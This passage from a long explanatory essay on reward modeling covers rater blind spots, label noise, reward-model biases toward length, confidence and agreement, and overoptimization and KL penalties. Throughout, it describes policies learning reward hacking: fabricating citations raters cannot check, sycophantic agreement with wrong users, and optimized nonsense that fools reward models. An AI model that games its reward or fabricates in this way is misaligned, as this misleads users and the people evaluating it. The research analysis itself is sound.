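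Giving all annotators the same instructions can weaken a shared bias or create one. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), NVIDIA told annotators to focus on the substance of an answer, then analyzed their written reasons. Only 5.9% of the reasons mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned factors related to sycophancy, which NVIDIA took as a sign that the guidance worked. Written reasons are weak evidence for this, because an annotator swayed by a confident tone may sincerely report that the answer seemed more correct. In the later dataset, the instructions for code asked annotators to check that there were enough comments to make it readable. This is sensible, but it gives every annotator the same reason to reward comments, including inaccurate ones that few annotators check against the code.

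### Whether variety and expertise help

Citations provide the best comparison between kinds of judges. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected more than 12,000 votes on answers from AI systems that search the web, on a platform that drew 11,650 users from 136 countries. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations. For about 800 conversations, an automated pipeline checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. The coefficient linking supporting citations to users' choices was 0.285, and the coefficient for irrelevant citations was 0.273. (Each is the rise in the log-odds of winning for a standardized increase in the number of such citations.)

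Voters from 136 countries therefore still seemed to share a weakness for citations that don't support the answer. People with different tastes and politics may all leave the links unopened. Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis is correlational, so users may have liked something else that accompanies irrelevant citations. The voters were also judging answers to their own questions, unlike most paid annotators.

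*SciArena* (2025) reports that researchers judging scientific answers favored citations that were relevant and correctly attached to claims, and that the number of citations influenced them less than it influenced Search Arena's users. Length also influenced them less, with a coefficient of 0.141 against 0.33. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed 12,249 of these comparisons, holding length and content constant. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference in citation count lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a similar increase in the diversity of its sources raised it by 1.8 points. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons by annotators with PhDs, answers also lost support when their in-text citations didn't match the reference list.

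These results suggest that a better-equipped pool of raters can penalize citation padding that other pools reward. They don't show that expertise was the cause, because the researchers also had access to the cited sources, judged only scientific questions, and saw answers from different systems. Testing expertise alone would require experts and laypeople to judge the same answers with the same access to sources. MultiPref has part of this design. Each comparison gets two judgments from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowd workers. An independent record of which answers were correct would show whether the two groups miss the same errors.

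Expertise may also shift a shared preference to a new feature instead of removing it. Hou and colleagues measure source diversity by how evenly an answer spreads its citations across sources, which a reader can roughly judge without opening them. A policy could raise this measure by citing more sources once each, whether or not they support the claims. Experts may be right to value diverse sources in today's answers, but after training the same preference could reward answers that only look well researched.

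### Merging groups that want different things

Annotators can also disagree because they want different things from an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues use *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that when every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, a standard reward model fitted to such data ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it wins against the others.

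The result can be a ranking that no group holds. In an example from the proof, three groups of annotators value three answers as follows.

| Share of annotators | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 | A, B, C |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 | B, C, A |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 | C, B, A |

Annotators compare answers A, B and C in pairs, and each picks the answer they value more. A beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 90% of the time. The average win rates are therefore 65% for B, 60% for A and 25% for C. The reward model learns the order B, A, C, although no annotator has that order, a majority prefers A to B, and A has the highest average value. Without the comparisons with C, A would have come first, so the developer's choice of which answers to compare can affect what training favors.

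Comparisons record which answer a person chose, but not how strongly they preferred it, so a minority who catch a serious error offer less protection against it. In the fabrication example, when three annotators in ten caught the fabrication, its average score was −0.5. Suppose the developer collects only choices, and annotators follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Those who miss the fabrication rate it one point higher and choose it 73% of the time. Those who catch it rate it four points lower and choose it about 2% of the time. The fabrication then wins 51.7% of comparisons, the learned gap is about +0.07, and training raises its frequency from 5% to between 9% and 10%, whereas training on average scores nearly eliminated it. Roughly a third of annotators would have to catch the fabrication before training stopped favoring it, compared with a fifth when scores were averaged. Labels that record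 strength, such as the "slightly better" to "much better" scale in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, preserve some of this information if the reward model uses it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, so that a wide range can flag disagreement. They tested it on data that mixed judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harmlessness, using prompts written to trick a model into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25.1% of these prompts. A version of their model that used a score from the low end of the range did so on 13.4%, while its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. Scoring answers this way could restore weight to a minority who notice a fabrication, but it can't help when nearly everyone misses it, because the data then contain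 no disagreement.

### Where anonymous raters can exert steady pressure

Whether a blind spot survives depends on the people who judge that kind of prompt, and that group can be much smaller than the whole workforce. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, one vendor supplied annotators for the general, science and code questions, and another supplied them for questions in other languages. The first vendor's annotators mostly gave clear preferences, while the second's ratings clustered near a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained people differently, although the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. Because a policy can detect a prompt's language and subject, training can fit it to each group's habits even when nothing identifies the individual annotator.

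Training with anonymous raters can therefore still teach a model to exploit the situations in which many raters err. The most likely cases are claims that would take most of the pool too long to check, specialist errors on prompts that go to generalists, misconceptions that many raters share, and omissions that the instructions don't tell raters to look for. The strength of the pressure depends on how many raters miss the fault and how much weight the dissenters' judgments get. A model can learn very little about exploiting one rater's vanity, political loyalties or occasional lapses unless the prompt shows who will judge the answer.

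## What the reward model learns from raters, and what errors it adds

A reward model scores answers that no rater has seen. It tends to spread raters' mistakes when they follow a pattern and correct them when they don't. It can also add mistakes of its own.

### Random slips and predictable mistakes

Suppose raters judge 1,000 pairs of answers, each with one correct and one wrong answer, and pick the wrong one in 200 pairs. If these mistakes are random, nothing in the text predicts them. The reward model then fits the data best by giving the correct answer an 80% chance of winning in every pair, so it ranks the correct answer first in all 1,000 pairs and is more accurate than the labels it was trained on. Now suppose the labels are still 80% accurate, but the raters make their 200 mistakes on exactly the pairs in which the wrong answer contains an invented reference. The reward model then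 fits the data best by ranking the answer with the invented reference first, so it repeats all 200 mistakes.

Random rating errors still shrink the better answer's lead. If raters flip one choice in five at random, the reward model learns a lead of about one point when it should be two. The effect on training is roughly the same as doubling β, so the policy moves less toward good and bad features alike.

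The reward model can learn raters' predictable mistakes only if it can detect what those mistakes depend on. The wording of a reference rarely shows whether the source exists. A reward model that can't distinguish real references from invented ones gives both the same score, which reflects how much raters like references on the whole. Training with this reward model can therefore encourage invented references on every topic, even if raters missed them only on obscure ones.

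A more capable reward model could judge truth more accurately than its raters. If raters reward true claims and punish false ones wherever they can check, the reward model may learn to score truth, even on topics where the raters were often wrong. But with enough labels on those topics, it fits the data better by learning which false claims raters notice than by scoring truth.

### Experiments with corrupted labels

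Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, tested how much label noise a reward model can tolerate. They used NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data, in which raters compare two answers on a seven-level scale from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). Their reward model, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, learns to score each answer and how large a score difference corresponds to each level.

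They corrupted between 25% and 100% of the training labels in one of two ways. Random noise replaced a label with a randomly chosen one of the seven levels. "Systematic shift noise" moved a label one level up or down with equal probability. They tested each reward model on two benchmarks of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, so guessing is right about 50% of the time.

| Labels corrupted | RewardBench, shifted labels | RewardBench, random labels | RM-Bench, shifted labels | RM-Bench, random labels |
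|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% | 67.3% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% | 66.9% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% | 65.5% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% | 64.7% | 45.2% |

The reward model still learned a good deal when three quarters of its labels were random. A random label lands on the original side of the scale three times in seven, so most of the pairs with a clear preference (about 57%) kept that preference and only 32% reversed it.

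The paper's main text describes performance at 25% random noise as equal to the clean baseline. That is true on RM-Bench, but accuracy on RewardBench fell by about four points. This drop may be due to chance. Accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions also changed by much more, rising from 72.6% to 88.1% when the share of shifted labels went from 75% to 100%, and noisier labels are very unlikely to have caused that rise.

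Despite its name, the systematic shift noise ignores the content of the answers and pushes labels up as often as down. It can turn a slight preference into a tie, or a tie into a slight preference, but it never reverses a preference. A blind spot, by contrast, moves labels in one direction whenever a certain feature is present. To imitate one, the researchers could have moved every label two levels toward the answer with an invented reference, which would have reversed many close judgments. The experiment supports the claim that reward models average out random mistakes, but it doesn't test how they respond to predictable ones. The closest evidence on that is still the part-of-speech experiment by Chong and colleagues, in which a language model learned the mistakes of a crowd's majority.

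Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, are more pessimistic. They argue that standard training makes reward models memorize wrong labels, particularly when the chance of an error depends on the content. If ρ(x) is the probability that the label on a prompt and answer x is wrong, the expected training loss on x is

(1 − ρ(x)) · (loss against the correct label) + ρ(x) · (loss against wrong labels)

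When the raters' error rate ρ is low for every kind of answer, correct labels outnumber wrong ones throughout. But an average error rate of 10% can include one kind of answer that raters get wrong 70% of the time, and for those answers the wrong labels outnumber the correct ones. A single mistake that the reward model memorizes does less damage, because the policy generates new answers and benefits only if the reward model generalizes the mistake to them.

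Pan and colleagues also used a program to look for suspect labels in public preference datasets. It flagged 3.6% of labels in HelpSteer and 6.1% in UltraFeedback, but 39.0% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP. The flagged labels are not confirmed errors, and some may reflect differences of opinion. The paper proposes training the reward model without labels that contradict those on similar answers. This should remove isolated mistakes but, like filtering by agreement, it may also discard the judgments of the few raters who caught an invented reference.

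### Errors that no rater made

A reward model learns from ordinary answers, so its scores for very unusual text can be almost arbitrary. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to search for nonsense that scores highly. Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a public reward model that had ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. On 100 test prompts, GPT-5's reference answers scored 17.5 on average, while the nonsense from two versions of the search averaged 33.6 and 43.8. In the stronger version, all 800 nonsense strings scored higher than the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. They consisted of repeated scraps of code, punctuation and words from several languages.

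Random token strings scored only −3.4 on average, and none beat the GPT-5 answer. So the reward model overrates particular patterns, which the search had to find, rather than nonsense in general. The same search worked on a reward model built on Qwen.

Ordinary training is much less likely to find such strings, because it keeps the KL penalty that Zhang and colleagues switched off. With the penalty's weight, β, at 0.1, a lead of 26.3 points (43.8 against 17.5) multiplies an answer's odds by e^263. But the nonsense could run to 2,048 tokens. At that length, the penalty cancels the whole lead if the reference model rates each token just 12% less likely, on average, than the tokens of an equally long sensible answer. The gap per token would be far greater for scraps of code and mixed languages, at least until the text starts repeating and becomes easy to predict.

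Nonsense of this kind also has little power to deceive, because anyone who reads the answer sees that it is worthless. It widens the gap between the training reward and the human reward, but the harm is to training itself. A run that drifts toward such text wastes computation, and the developer has to repair the reward model and restart from an earlier checkpoint. Even a mild quirk uses up some of the policy's movement on changes nobody wanted.

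### Shortcuts in current reward models

Biases toward length, formatting, confidence and agreement fall between raters' blind spots and errors specific to the reward model. Readers can see these features, and each often accompanies quality, so raters and reward models may both rely on them too much. For example, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models and AI judges strongly preferred answers in list form.

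Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for such shortcuts in five public reward models, four of them near the top of current rankings. To test for length bias, they took school mathematics problems and compared a wrong answer with each of two correct ones, a short one of about 170 words and a padded one of about 480. Length should not affect how often the correct answer ranks first. An older reward model did little better than chance when the answers had normal lengths, but strongly favored the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models were instead more likely to rank the wrong answer first when the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this overcorrected.

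All five reward models gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. The researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers and left others direct. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at ranking it above a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong and only one was hedged, the models scored the direct one higher, although the hedged one is more honest.

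To test for a preference for agreement, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions on which a reward model ranked the correct answer first when the user gave no opinion. When they added a wrong suggestion from the user, the reward models favored the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, with Skywork-Llama-8B at 31%. Shapira and colleagues' earlier experiment could not show whether the preference for agreement is confined to questions the evaluator can't answer. These reward models showed it even on questions they could answer, which suggests that at least part of it is diffuse. The result is weaker evidence about the raters, because the questions they could check may differ from those a reward model can answer.

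Some of these shortcuts are fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues compared a reward model's internal activations on hedged and direct answers, found the direction in which they differed, and removed the component along that direction before the model computed its score. This reduced the penalty on hedged answers. The same technique worked for length, and partly for a preference for options in certain positions. Applying all the corrections together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The technique did not work well for agreement with the user. Users' suggestions are often right, and the correction could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing some other loss.

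Fein and colleagues did not train policies against these reward models, so their results show what the reward models score highly but not how far training would shift a policy toward it.

### A length penalty and its side effects

Much of the same team took that step in a later paper, *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026). They trained a small chat model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, against Skywork-Llama-8B using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. In some runs they subtracted a penalty of 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They repeated each setting four times, then tested the models on TriviaQA, which has factual questions with free-form answers, and MMLU, which is multiple-choice.

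| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The heavier penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model also became more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA. Its confidence also became a worse guide to its accuracy. A correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one about 72% of the time without the penalty and 65% with the heavier penalty. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that correcting one bias in the reward pushes the policy toward a correlated feature. They explain that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words, and that reward models already favor confident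 answers.

The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 percentage points in the runs with no penalty to 43 in those with the heavier one. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of the 19 added points, and higher confidence for the rest. Accuracy also varied widely between runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 29% to 52%. A penalty of 8 takes 16 points off a 200-token answer, almost as much as the same reward model gave the average GPT-5 answer in the gibberish study. Such a heavy penalty may have damaged free-form answering in ways that have little to do with confidence. The unchanged MMLU score doesn't rule this out, since its answers are single letters.

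In the runs without a penalty, 600 steps of training against Skywork-Llama-8B did not change the policy's stated confidence, even though Fein and colleagues found that this reward model penalizes doubt and often favors agreement with a wrong user. When a user challenged a correct answer, the policy abandoned it slightly less often than before training, in 58% of cases compared with 65%. An obvious bias in the reward model thus produced no measurable harm of the same kind in the policy. However, these were short runs on a small model, and a stated probability on a quiz question may not reflect the tone of ordinary answers.

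### Why the pressure moved

The covariance formula for weak optimization shows how a length penalty can raise confidence. Let c be the confidence an answer expresses, ℓ its length in hundreds of tokens, r the reward before the penalty and λ the size of the penalty. Then

change in average confidence ≈ [ Cov(c, r) − λ · Cov(c, ℓ) ] / β

If confident answers tend to be shorter, Cov(c, ℓ) is negative and the penalty pushes confidence up. This extra push is the same size even if confidence doesn't affect the reward model's score. The same holds exactly in the simplified model that Lamparth and colleagues use for their proofs.

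This weakens the idea that training searches for whichever evaluator weakness remains. The penalty favors any trait that correlates with brevity in the reference model's answers, whether or not an evaluator would notice it. If short answers had been more cautious, the same penalty would have lowered confidence.

GRPO can nevertheless shift pressure from one shortcut to another more directly, because it usually divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose that differences in length alone would give a group's scores a standard deviation of 2 points, differences in confidence alone would give them 1 point, and the two are independent. The total standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24, so one point gained through confidence counts as 0.45. If the developer removes the effect of length, the standard deviation falls to 1 and the same point counts as 1. The push toward confidence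 more than doubles, even though the reward model gives confidence the same number of points as before.

Coarse shortcuts like these mostly create diffuse pressure. A reward model that penalizes hedging does so in right and wrong answers, on easy and obscure topics. Lamparth and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that confidence rose more in evaluators' blind spots, because no people judged the answers and nobody sorted the TriviaQA questions by how easily a rater could check them. The weaker link between confidence and accuracy is consistent with training that targeted those blind spots, but also with a policy that had become worse at answering.

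Repeated rounds of correction could direct training more towards evaluators' blind spots. Developers repair the biases they notice, such as padding or too many lists, and leave those they miss. Each repair can strengthen the remaining biases, which are increasingly the ones that are hard to see. Training and repair together would then act like a search for blind spots, even though the training algorithm only follows the reward. How far this has gone in commercial pipelines is unknown, because developers publish little about the sequence of their repairs.

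Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers, the usual check, can show whether correcting a reward model removed a bias, replaced it with another or did harm, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer. The outcome also depends on which features occur together in the answers of the model being trained. In their proof, the same corrected reward model succeeds with one reference model and fails with another. They recommend optimizing a policy against the corrected reward and measuring the length, confidence, sycophancy and accuracy of its answers. They reviewed 30 published correction methods, and none had enough reported results to rule out that it had replaced one bias with another.

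### Evidence that would show a learned blind spot

A fine-grained blind spot is harder to demonstrate than a preference for length, because the evidence has to connect the reward model's error to the raters' error. A researcher could write pairs of answers that differ only in whether a reference is real or invented. Raters would be able to look up the source for only half the pairs. They would judge all the pairs under normal working conditions, then again with a list of the real sources, and the changes in their judgments would show where they had missed invented references.

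If the reward model had learned this blind spot, it would penalize invented references on questions that raters can check but not on the others, where it might even reward them. The pattern should also appear on topics absent from its training data, since otherwise the model may only have memorized particular labels. A second reward model, trained on the same answers with corrected labels, would show where the error came from. If it still didn't penalize the same references, the reward model probably lacked the knowledge to detect them, whereas if it did, the error came from the raters' labels. The researcher would then still have to train a policy and test whether the odds of an invented reference rose more on the uncheckable questions.

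The closest existing evidence is another group's audit of Skywork-Llama-8B, summarized by Lamparth and colleagues. The auditors rewrote answers without changing their length and compared the reward model's scores with the judgments of a strong language model. Of the 17 features tested, the reward model favored 10 that the judge disliked. One was triple spaces between words, which any rater would notice. Others were invented supporting details and a fabricated quotation attributed to a named official, which a busy rater could easily miss. Because the judge was a language model, the audit doesn't show whether the reward model's preference for fabrications came from its raters or arose independently of them. The auditors also caution that a policy trained against the reward model won't necessarily pick up its biases.

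## How far training pushes a model toward its reward

How much a reward model's mistake changes the policy depends on how strongly training optimizes the reward. In the fabricated-citation example, where β was 0.1, a reward gap of 0.5 raised fabrication from 5% to 89% of answers. With a larger β, the same flawed reward would raise fabrication much less.

| β | Relative weight on fabricating answers | Fabrication after training | KL divergence in nats |
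|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 8% | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 12.5% | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 39% | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 148 | 89% | 2.3 |

The last column counts only the change in how often the model fabricates. Real training changes many other features too, so its total divergence would be larger.

### Measuring optimization strength

The value of β alone is a poor measure of optimization strength because its effect depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Researchers therefore often report how far the policy has moved from the reference model, in nats.

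For best-of-n sampling, in which the reward model picks the highest-scoring of n answers, they use a simple formula:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The divergence formula can be derived by ranking the reference model's answers by reward, with u as the share of answers that score no higher than a given one. Selecting the best of n samples multiplies that answer's probability by about n · u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 samples all have to score lower. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers, or ln n + (n − 1) · E[ln u]. Among selected answers, E[ln u] is −1/n, which gives ln n − (n − 1)/n.

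The standard formula for the KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the original model, ln n − (n − 1)/n, gives about 1.8 nats for the best of 16 answers, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely answers, the true divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. The formula is accurate when every answer is improbable and n is small enough that the model rarely writes the same answer twice. This is usually true of long answers but not of one-word ones.

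In the citation example, if the reward depended only on whether an answer contained a fabrication, best-of-16 would return a fabrication whenever at least one of the 16 answers had one, which happens 56% of the time. The true divergence would then be about 1.0 nat, not 1.8. A reward gap of any size, even 0.05, would give the same 56%, because best-of-n uses only the ranking.

A measured divergence limits how much a behavior can have changed. If training raises fabrication on some question from 5% to 89%, the policy must have moved at least 2.3 nats on that question. But researchers usually report an average over all prompts. If the change affects only the 1% of prompts on which evaluators can't check citations, it adds just 0.023 nats to the average. So a low average can rule out a large general change in behavior, but not one confined to a blind spot.

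### The overoptimization curves

The best-known measurements of what happens as a policy moves further come from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Comparing the training reward with the true one at many points would have required a great many human labels, so the paper used a reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT project. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The paper then used 90,000 of those labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimized policies against them.

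The score from the small reward model kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the gold score:

- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · ln d)

Here R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The researchers fitted the constants a and b separately for each method; a governs the early gains, and b governs how fast they fade. The square root is a natural choice because, when rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the largest possible gain in average reward for a given divergence is σ · √2 · d, which is proportional to d.

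The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). If a is 1 and b is 0.2, the peak comes at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, equivalent to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. If b is 0.4 instead, the peak comes at about 1.6 nats, or the best of 12, and the largest gain is half as big. So the same amount of optimization can be safe with one reward model and harmful with another.

Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000 and found that it predicted results up to n = 60,000. They noted that the reinforcement learning curve is probably wrong very close to the starting point, where its slope becomes infinite.

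Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started better. But its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was nearly the same for both policies. By contrast, NVIDIA more recently observed that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model. The 2022 experiment compared only two policy sizes, both small by current standards.

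The KL penalty also helped less than its role in the standard objective suggests. Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without it. When they added it, the policy scored higher on the small reward model at a given divergence, but its gold score was no higher. The penalty made the policy settle earlier along the same curve, much as stopping the run early would. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

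Random error in the reward model can't explain why the gold score falls. If the reward model's score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, then the share of each extra point that reflects real improvement is

Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(noise) )

When the two variances are equal, half of every point gained is a real improvement, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall they observed mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), makes this a central part of its explanation of reward hacking. It argues that strong optimization moves the policy into rare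 kinds of output, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

Training can exploit human raters' blind spots even in ordinary answers. A fabricated citation that raters can't check earns extra reward, so training favors fabrication from the first step. Keeping the model close to the reference model limits how much more often it fabricates citations, but doesn't remove the pressure to do so.

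The 2022 curves don't measure this kind of pressure. They show how a policy exploits the difference between a small reward model and a large one that served as the gold standard. The large model's scores counted as correct by definition, so people's errors in judging quality played no part. Gao and colleagues acknowledged this and cited the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object as an example of what their setup leaves out. They also did not expect that their models could actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

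### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

The same pattern appears with direct preference optimization and similar methods, although they have no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three of these methods with seven values of β each. It measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

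As the policies moved further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. In runs with a weak KL constraint, the best result often came after the first quarter of a single pass through the data, and further training made the summaries worse. The reinforcement learning curve from 2022 fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about as well.

Here the size of the policy did matter. The smallest model began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the largest, trained with one of the three methods, showed little or no deterioration. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier result. Gao and colleagues enlarged the policy but kept the reward model fixed, whereas in these methods the same network serves as both, so enlarging the policy also improves the implicit reward.

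Rafailov and colleagues also measured how closely each model's implicit reward followed the length of its answers. The link was stronger in smaller models and under a tight KL constraint. They suggest that a model relies more on simple features when it has little capacity or when the constraint keeps it from changing much. If they are right, weak optimization mostly produces diffuse pressure toward features such as length, and a model learns the subtler patterns that targeting requires only if it is more capable or more strongly optimized. They tested this only for length, and GPT-4 may have shared some of the preferences in the training data.

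### When a KL penalty fails

The usual argument for the penalty is that a policy close to the reference model can't do much damage. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this depends on how often the reward model makes enormous mistakes. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

The reward is true quality plus an error. The error is light-tailed if extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast, as in a normal distribution, and heavy-tailed if they become rare more slowly. When the reward is heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence from the original model arbitrarily close to zero.

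For example, suppose the reference model's answers score above t with probability 1/t³, and a second policy behaves the same way except that it gives answers scoring above t with probability 10/t. These answers add more than ten points to the second policy's average reward, whatever t is. If t is 100, they make up 10% of its output and its divergence from the reference model is about 1.1 nats. If t is 10,000, they make up 0.1% and the divergence is 0.02 nats. If t is a million, the divergence is 0.0003 nats. If rewards were normally distributed instead, a divergence of 0.02 nats could raise the average by at most a fifth of a standard deviation.

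If the high scores come from errors, this policy has gained a lot of reward though its answers have barely improved. A developer who read a few hundred of them would probably notice nothing unusual.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely produce a different policy. In the example with t at 10,000, the reference model writes an overrated answer about once in a trillion attempts, so a run that samples a few million answers would almost certainly never encounter one unless it got there in smaller steps.

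Reward models in 2024 also appeared to be light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model with Starling 7B-alpha, a public reward model, and the scores looked roughly normal. They then searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have moved 13 nats from the reference model and gained only about 0.02 points. The nonsense strings that Zhang and colleagues later found outscored ordinary answers by much more, so these results may not hold for newer reward models.

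A bounded reward removes this particular danger because its error on any single answer can't be enormous. Examples include an automatic test that returns 0 or 1 and a rubric with a maximum score.

Optimization can still fail when the error is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that optimization raises true quality without limit if the error is both light-tailed and independent of quality, but they acknowledge that real errors don't seem to be independent. In one of their examples, the reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes large, normally distributed errors on middling ones. The errors average zero at every level of quality, yet strong optimization favors middling answers with large positive errors over excellent answers, so true quality stays in the middling range. Blind spots also violate the independence condition. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the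 KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

### Optimization strength in current pipelines

Developers now use the KL penalty selectively. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that recent projects have abandoned it on tasks with rule-based rewards because it slows training and may not improve the result. They warn that leaving it out is riskier when the reward comes from a reward model or an AI judge.

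The most detailed public figures come from open models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two reasoning models. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps with rewards for correct answers and proper format. Each step used 16 answers per question for 32 questions, so the run scored about 5.3 million answers. The KL coefficient, which sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from a reference model, was 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps.

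For R1 itself, DeepSeek added a later stage of 1,700 steps that also covered general questions. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400, because it had found that more training with these rewards could lead to reward hacking. It avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks for the same reason.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports thousands of steps of reinforcement learning and a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pre-training cost. DeepSeek found that different subjects benefit from different KL penalties, and that a weak penalty or none could work better in mathematics. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning stage for Olmo 3, a family of fully open models, with verifiable rewards, about 105,000 prompts and no KL penalty.

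| Model and stage | Amount of reinforcement learning | KL penalty | Source of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10,400 steps | 0.001, with a new reference model every 400 steps | Automatic checks |
| DeepSeek-R1, second stage | 1,700 steps, the last 400 with preference rewards | Largely the same settings as R1's first stage, which used 0.001 | Automatic checks and reward models |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Thousands of steps | Varies by subject | Automatic checks and a judge with rubrics |
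| Olmo 3 (7B) | About 105,000 prompts | None | Automatic checks |

These coefficients are hard to compare. *Through the Valley* (2025), a study of small reasoning models, used 0.0001. *WildTrace* (2026) set β to 5 when training an Olmo 3 model with direct preference optimization. That method uses no external reward, so a β of 5 doesn't mean what it would in training that does.

When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, it rescaled the rewards for each question to a standard deviation of 1. Under the textbook formula for the optimal policy, a KL penalty coefficient of 0.001 would multiply the odds of an answer by e^1000 for every standard deviation of extra reward. No run gets close to that optimum. With a penalty this weak, the number and size of the training steps determine how far the policy moves.

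Replacing the reference model during training loosens the limit further, because the penalty then measures distance from a recent version of the policy. R1-Zero's reference model was replaced every 400 steps, so the penalty didn't count how far the policy had moved before the latest replacement. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also combines a KL penalty with periodic resets of the reference model, to keep long runs stable. The policy can therefore be far from the model it started from even when its divergence from the latest reference model is low.

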